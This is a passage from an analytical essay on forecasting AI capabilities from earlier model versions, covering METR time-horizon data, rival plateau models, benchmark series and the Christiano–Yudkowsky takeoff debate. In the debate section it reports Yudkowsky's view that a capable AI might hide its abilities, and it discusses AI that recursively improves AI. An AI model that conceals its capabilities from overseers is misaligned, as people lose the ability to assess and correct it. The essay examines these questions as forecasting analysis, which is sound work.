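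METR has few long tasks, so estimates for the strongest models are the least reliable. The enlarged set has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage among shorter tasks. Much of the progress in 2025 was on tasks that take a person one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks, whose topics were public. A laboratory could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

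METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical error whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. It also considers errors in the human times, which probably inflate the strongest models' horizons. Correcting these might lower those horizons by another 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60. With a doubling every 89 days, a 20 per cent cut equals about a month of progress and a 60 per cent cut about four months. Errors of that size hardly affect a trend over six years, but they can easily reverse the order of two neighbouring models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although they came out 15 months apart and the later model was plainly better.

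By early 2026, leading models could complete most of the tasks at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All three projections in the table exceed 16 hours, so METR can't tell which was right until it has longer tasks.

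### A rival model that predicts a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as leading, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

Ge and colleagues began by fitting a single logistic S-curve to the horizons. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes in June. A logistic curve is at half its limit at the inflection point, which puts the limit at little more than 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its margin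 of error was wide enough to include 200 minutes, but the margin for Opus 4.6 starts at 318. The single curve now looks untenable as a forecast, although Ge and colleagues had offered it only as a description of the data.

Their main model has two S-curves:

horizon = *γ*₁ × *b*(*t*) × [1 + *γ*₂*r*(*t*)]

The curve *b* represents the base model's abilities, and *r* represents the abilities added by reasoning training, with *r* set to zero for models without it. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues argue that base abilities had begun to level off as scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. This is a chain of S-curves like the one from propellers to jets. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming another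 breakthrough as large as reasoning.

The two-part model fits the horizons better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340. This is little evidence about which will forecast better, because the two-part model has more parameters and Ge and colleagues measured both on the data they had used for fitting. They also measured errors in minutes, so a 20-minute miss counts the same for an AI model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a horizon of a few seconds. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

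Their forecast stays close to METR's long-term trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Starting from the best models of November 2025, a seven-month doubling gives a horizon of 6 to 11 hours on that date, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February. So both curves were probably too low in the period where they agree.

The curves diverge after July, but the horizons they then predict are mostly too long for METR's tasks to measure, which leaves the ECI as indirect evidence. The reasoning curve is at half its limit at its inflection point. If base abilities had nearly stopped improving by then, the horizon could grow by less than a factor of two after that point, to perhaps 12 to 21 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the curves diverge, scored 17 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5. That is about 0.74 of Ho and colleagues' units, which by their formula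 would multiply the horizon by 15, from GPT-5's 138 minutes to around 35 hours. The formula is based on models from 2025 and earlier and may not hold this far up the scale. But the ECI shows no plateau by September 2026, and Astra scored above the line through o1 and GPT-5. A plateau that starts somewhat later than Ge and colleagues estimated would be consistent with everything measured so far.

### The forecast for October 2028

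Ho and colleagues also made a forecast by extending the trend in the best models' capability, which had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Three more years at that rate would bring capability to about 4.4 units in October 2028, a gain they describe as two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They convert this level to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

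At a capability of 4.4 units, the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of full-time work at 40 hours. The figure of 17 weeks counts 168-hour weeks and corresponds to a slightly higher capability, about 4.5. A reader who pictures 17 ordinary working weeks will greatly underestimate the forecast at either capability.

Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Growth in computing could slow, or AI systems could speed up AI research. To test the method, they drew the line using data only up to September 2024, a date they chose as unfavourable because reasoning models appeared just afterwards. The line would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. It did much better than the line from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which was based on two models from a slow period.

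About a third of the forecast period has passed. At 23 points per unit, a rise of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 implies an ECI of 164 for September 2026, with a confidence interval of 161 to 167. GPT-6 Astra's ECI is 167, at the top of that interval.

In the same paper, Ho and colleagues also fitted a trend whose rate could change once. The best fit rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The later rate gives a score of 167 for September 2026, which is what Astra scored. They had good reasons not to rely on it. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration, and in simulated data without an acceleration their method wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time. One accurate forecast could also be luck. But the choice of rate makes a large difference to the forecast for 2028, as the formula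 shows when each rate starts from GPT-5's 2.65 units.

| Rise per year (units) | Capability, October 2028 | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.352 (before April 2024) | 3.7 | 150 |
| 0.55 (whole period) | 4.3 | 1,300 |
| 0.689 (since April 2024) | 4.7 | 6,200 |

### Several generations on one fixed test

A scale that combines benchmarks depends on assumptions about how they relate to one another. Giving the same questions to several generations of one company's models avoids those assumptions, but it is a narrower test.

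In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a test of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. Another AI model graded the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human ones. The forecasts in the table add the average gain per release so far, as in the iPhone example.

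| Release | Score (%) | Gain | Forecast from earlier releases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7 | 16.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 4.2 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 2.3 | 95.4 |

Here the forecasts are too high. The largest gain came with GPT-4.1, although it was numbered like a minor update. The move to a new whole number brought a quarter of that gain.

Patel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to scores approaching the ceiling, which is probably partly right. Three leading models from different companies all failed 6 per cent of the checklist items, so the practical maximum may be nearer 94 than 100. But a stricter score, which counts only answers that satisfy the whole checklist, also rose by just 1.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, to 47.6 per cent. A few unreasonable items could hold this score down too, since one missed item fails the whole answer.

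Another possibility is that developers were improving other abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 per cent, no better than the much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.4. Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's training emphasised software engineering. If so, a forecast of business analysis performance based on programming tests would have been wrong even though the model did improve.

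In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six of Google's Gemini models nine short tests adapted from the format of human intelligence tests. All four researchers list a Google affiliation. These are the percentages of correct answers on four of the tests.

| Gemini model | Algebra puzzles in words | Similar puzzles in pictures | Completing a visual pattern | Finding what is missing from a picture |
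|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

The rates of improvement differ widely, and each test's early results were a poor guide to its later ones. Progress on the missing-object test seemed to have stopped after three models, but scores rose 26 points over the next three. Scores on the picture puzzles did not improve from 1.5 Flash to 1.5 Pro, then rose 41 points with the next model.

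Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that an architectural bias towards language holds back visual reasoning, and they describe progress on finding missing objects as largely stagnant. Their table only partly supports this. The newest model does equally well on the puzzles in words and in pictures, so whatever slowed progress on the picture version did not prevent it. The tests are also small, and with 49 pictures, one more correct answer adds 2 points. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models, so the series mixes changes of generation with changes of size. OpenAI's models showed similarly uneven progress on the visual tests, but two of the six could not process images.

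Some abilities may not improve even while closely related ones do. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models about scientific advances published after their training data ended. Accuracy at choosing which of four methods would succeed rose from 53 per cent for GPT-4o to 79 per cent for GPT-5.4. Accuracy at predicting whether an advance would happen at all went from 52 to 49 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The two models answered partly different questions, because the newer one's training data ended later, but that is unlikely to explain why only one ability improved.

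### Forecasts that people committed to in advance

Hindcasts let the researcher choose the trend line after seeing the result. Forecasts published beforehand are better evidence, but few exist for AI.

In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reviews a forecast she made on 14 January 2026. Extending the long-term trend from the longest horizon then measured, about five hours, gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. The following month METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. She judged her estimate much too low and now guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year.

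Cotra doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. She gives more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She also doubts that METR will be able to measure the horizon at the end of the year. If it can't, her original forecast will never be properly scored, even though it now appears wrong.

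In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores.

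These forecasters underestimated progress, as did forecasts that extended the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-4o or the trend in METR's early data. This is weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI than it seems, because the errors share a cause. Reasoning models improved much faster than earlier ones, and anyone who did not expect this would have underestimated progress on every measure it affected. If progress slows unexpectedly, the same methods will overestimate it.

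Forecasts of more distant events can't be scored yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers checked and revised it. The report also describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Such a large revision in one year suggests that at least one of the two forecasts was poor, but it doesn't show which.

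## Which arguments support or undercut a forecast from earlier versions?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, so people who disagree about it have to argue over why a series of products should continue its past trend or depart from it. Most of these arguments come from disputes about AI, but they also apply to other products.

### A slightly worse version usually comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In outline:

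- Many people are trying to build the most useful system they can.
- A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody can build it earlier.
- The slightly worse version is nearly as useful, so it is worth building as soon as possible.
- Therefore, a system that does something very well usually comes after one that does it slightly worse.

Christiano used this to forecast that, if AI transforms the world economy, output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. He therefore expects a period of extraordinary growth that still leaves some time to react. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano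 gives a sudden change about a one in three chance.

The argument depends on competition between companies, not on each version being built from the last. Suppose one company improves its product by 20 points a year and releases a version every January. The best score on the market then jumps by 20 points each January. If ten companies improve at the same pace and spread their annual releases evenly over the year, the best score rises by 2 points about every five weeks, even if the companies share no code, parts or staff. Without competition, building each version from the last doesn't guarantee a smooth record, because a company with no rivals could hold back five years of improvements and release them all at once.

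The companies must also be competing on the metric that the forecaster tracks. In the AI Impacts collection, jumps were rarer in trends close to a product's main purpose than in trends for single features, such as a ship's size. Christiano's argument implies this pattern, but only six of the trends were close to a product's main purpose.

Even if the argument is right, it only gives a reason not to expect the next product to be far above the trend. The product could still fall below the trend if all the competitors ran out of improvements at the same time.

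### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated it with him in an online chat. He accepted that a technology nearly always has a precursor, but denied that a precursor with most of the technology must have a similar share of its impact. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions.

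Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, and thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold. If each neutron produces *k* neutrons in the next generation, one neutron becomes *k*ⁿ on average after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 neutrons, while a *k* of 1.001 gives about 22,000. This 0.2 per cent difference in *k* determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

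Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up in stages. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month, or an hour. Alexander mostly sides with Christiano here. Programs that help AI researchers a little already existed in 2021, and he can't see what in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Better AI could bring no benefit for a long time and then a sudden leap, but he thinks this specific prediction needs specific evidence.

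Yudkowsky also doubted that enough people are trying. He argued that important inventions often come from a neglected corner of a large field. Many companies were spending heavily on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with similar computing resources was building a Go program like it. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a contest among individual programmers, which he thought was worth a few years of progress. He expected fewer such leaps once companies were investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument weaker for any product that few people are working on.

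Human evolution is the most awkward case for Christiano. By Alexander's account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans developed mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Change can be gradual on the metric under selection and very fast on others. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and suddenly sells millions.

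The reply assumes that developers don't leave such gaps. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether people will pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If they overlook one for long enough, progress could be abrupt when someone finds it. This seems most likely for abilities that nobody is measuring or selling.

Yudkowsky objects more generally to extending trends, because a trend depends on the resources behind it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half with human engineers doing the work. If they could think a million times faster and nothing else delayed them, the same amount of thought would take 47 seconds. In practice, as Alexander notes, factories and experiments would delay them. But Yudkowsky is right that a past rate of improvement is a poor guide once a product starts to speed up its own development. If that happens gradually,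 forecasters should at least see doubling times getting shorter.

### What each side accepts as evidence

Christiano is willing to predict benchmark results, revenue or the number of jobs that AI does, and has invited Yudkowsky to suggest another measure. Yudkowsky objects that a smooth trend is of little use unless somebody knows where on it the important abilities will appear.

One example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate, showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity on a standard collection of text. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have told from these scores when a model would become useful. Both can be right, because a forecaster could have predicted GPT-3's perplexity quite well without knowing what people would be able to do with it.

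Yudkowsky doesn't expect revenue or economic growth to give much warning either. Regulators may keep products such as self-driving cars off the market for years, and a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities. His view is hard to test because, if he is right, the usual measures could stay smooth until shortly before a catastrophe.

Both sides also cite history. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships. Several of these cases are less clear than they look. Nuclear weapons were not a jump in explosive power per dollar, and the *Great Eastern* probably was a jump in ship size. A few hand-picked cases can support either side, so a collection assembled by a fixed rule is better evidence.

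Some months later the two found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Two systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability, somebody who had found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the result is weak evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, because a steep, smooth trend in mathematical ability would have produced it too.

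### Many small innovations

Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson on similar questions in 2008. As Alexander describes it, Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, through many inventions over decades, each of which helped people to make others. His case for steady progress is roughly this:

- Most progress comes from a large number of small innovations.
- Whether one of them succeeds depends little on whether the others do.
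- Therefore, total progress is steadier than the progress of any single product.

The averaging resembles that of successive steps over a long period, except that here many innovations can contribute at the same time. Suppose innovation *i* adds *v*ᵢ to total performance if it works, and each has an independent one in two chance of working. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its expected value, is

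√(Σ*v*ᵢ²)/Σ*v*ᵢ

With 100 innovations worth 1 point each, the expected total is 50 points, and the actual total will usually be within 10 per cent of that, between 45 and 55.

The best reply is that a few innovations can dominate the total. Suppose each of 100 innovations has an even chance of working, and 99 are worth 1 point each while the last is worth 99. The expected total is 99 points, with a standard deviation of about 50 per cent of that. The total will be near 50 if the large innovation fails and near 149 if it works, and almost never near 99. The forecast now depends mainly on that one innovation, even though there are as many innovations as before.

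Innovations vary enormously in value. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff reported in 2000 that the most valuable tenth of the inventions in their samples earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns. The effect of this variation on the total depends on how common the very largest values are. Suppose that the share of innovations worth more than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is above 2, having a thousand times as many innovations reduces the total's fluctuations, relative to its size, by a factor of about 32. If *α* is 1.5, the factor is only ten. If *α* is below 1, the largest innovation remains a substantial share of the total however many there are.

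Innovations may not be independent either. Reasoning training improved AI models on many benchmarks at once, so combining those benchmarks into an index could not average out its effect. Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing for a whole economy, where many unrelated industries contribute, than for AI models that all use similar methods.

A steady total also doesn't show which innovations will produce it. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be *emulations*, detailed computer copies of individual human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation.

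### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. Early programs could translate some simple sentences, which encouraged researchers to expect good translations of everything else. Bar-Hillel came to think that they were making a mistake, which he called the fallacy of the first step. The reasoning he criticised goes like this:

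- A method can already do a task badly.
- Work on the method has been making it better.
- Therefore, more work of the same kind will eventually make it good.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that it usually takes much less to get from not doing something to doing it badly than from doing it badly to doing it well. In 1960 he gave an example from machine translation, in which a child finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Dictionaries and rules of grammar don't contain that information, so improving them would not have been enough to translate the sentence correctly.

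*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) applies the objection to AI as a whole. Dreyfus, a philosopher, had criticised the field since the 1960s. The New York Review of Books, reviewing an earlier work of his, said he gave many examples of small early successes leading to overconfidence. The 2012 paper compares AI researchers to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing. Dreyfus argues that they count each improvement as progress because they have already assumed that the last step will succeed.

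Early success can be evidence that a method will work, though not a guarantee, just as a good first year is evidence that a new business will succeed. How strong the evidence is depends on the method and the goal. Dreyfus therefore goes too far when he concludes that there is no reason to think AI is making progress, or is even possible.

The history of machine translation both supports and undercuts forecasting from earlier versions. Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, yet programs can now translate his sentence about the pen correctly. Their developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text instead of completing the dictionaries and rules of the 1950s. Someone who forecast good machine translation in 1955 was eventually right about the goal, but wrong about the method if they expected dictionaries and rules to achieve it.

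A theory that puts the present and the goal on the same scale would help to show that an early success is progress toward the goal. Rocket engineers had such a theory. The German V-2 of the 1940s had a range of about 320 kilometres. Without air resistance, a missile needs a launch speed of about 1,750 metres per second to fly that far, and about 6,000 to fly 5,500 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to New York. Engineers could therefore calculate that they had a little under a third of the speed needed for the longer flight, and could see that no law of physics prevented them from reaching it with larger rockets built in stages. For someone trying to gain height by climbing a hill, the same kind of calculation would show that progress must stop at the top.

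Without such a theory, a forecaster can ask critics to name an obstacle in advance and then see whether the method overcomes it. Progress on the hardest part of a task is better evidence than progress on the easy parts, which researchers tend to do first. If somebody overcame the obstacle by switching to another method, the success is evidence about the new method rather than the original one.

### Extendible methods

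Dreyfus cites a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, *The Singularity*, which offers a reason to expect a series to continue past its first success. Chalmers defines an *extendible method* as one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. His argument is:

- If people build an AI as intelligent as a human, they will do so by an extendible method.
- If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
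- Extending it will produce a more intelligent AI.
- Therefore, unless something prevents it, an AI more intelligent than humans will follow soon after the first human-level one.

Not every way of producing intelligence is extendible. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but doing this more often or more carefully doesn't produce ever more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since better copying makes an emulation more accurate, but even a perfect copy is only as good as the original. Chalmers allows that emulations could still help indirectly, because they might run on faster computers or researchers might learn from them how to modify the design.

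He thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more likely to be extendible. Programmers can usually improve a working program, and developers can improve a learning method or run it for longer.

Chalmers then argues that an AI more intelligent than its designers should also be better at designing AI, so it can build a still better one, which can do the same. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the tenth successor is 2.6 times as capable as the first system and the fiftieth is 117 times as capable. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, even though every successor is better than its predecessor.

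Alexander illustrates the same uncertainty with an imaginary researcher who can improve his own brain. The second breakthrough might take longer than the first because he has already made the easiest one, or less time because he is now more intelligent. Nobody can tell from the first breakthrough which effect will be larger.

Diminishing returns are one of several obstacles Chalmers lists. There may be a limit to intelligence not far above the human level, or humans may not be intelligent enough to start the process. The ability that keeps improving may be only weakly related to the abilities people care about. Finally, people or AI systems may be able to build the next generation but not want to, or a disaster or a shortage of resources may stop them.

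This argument relies heavily on its definition of an extendible method, which almost guarantees that somebody can use the method to produce a better system. It is harder to find out whether a particular method is extendible, and for how long. Past versions provide some evidence. If developers have improved a method five times, a sixth improvement is more plausible, but the method could still be close to its limit. Optical lithography remained extendible for decades after experts expected it to stop, while propellers reached their limit within a few years of the 1939 speed record.

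The argument is about the method, not the finished product, so it can hold even if a company discards all of a model's weights or, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, decides not to release the model.
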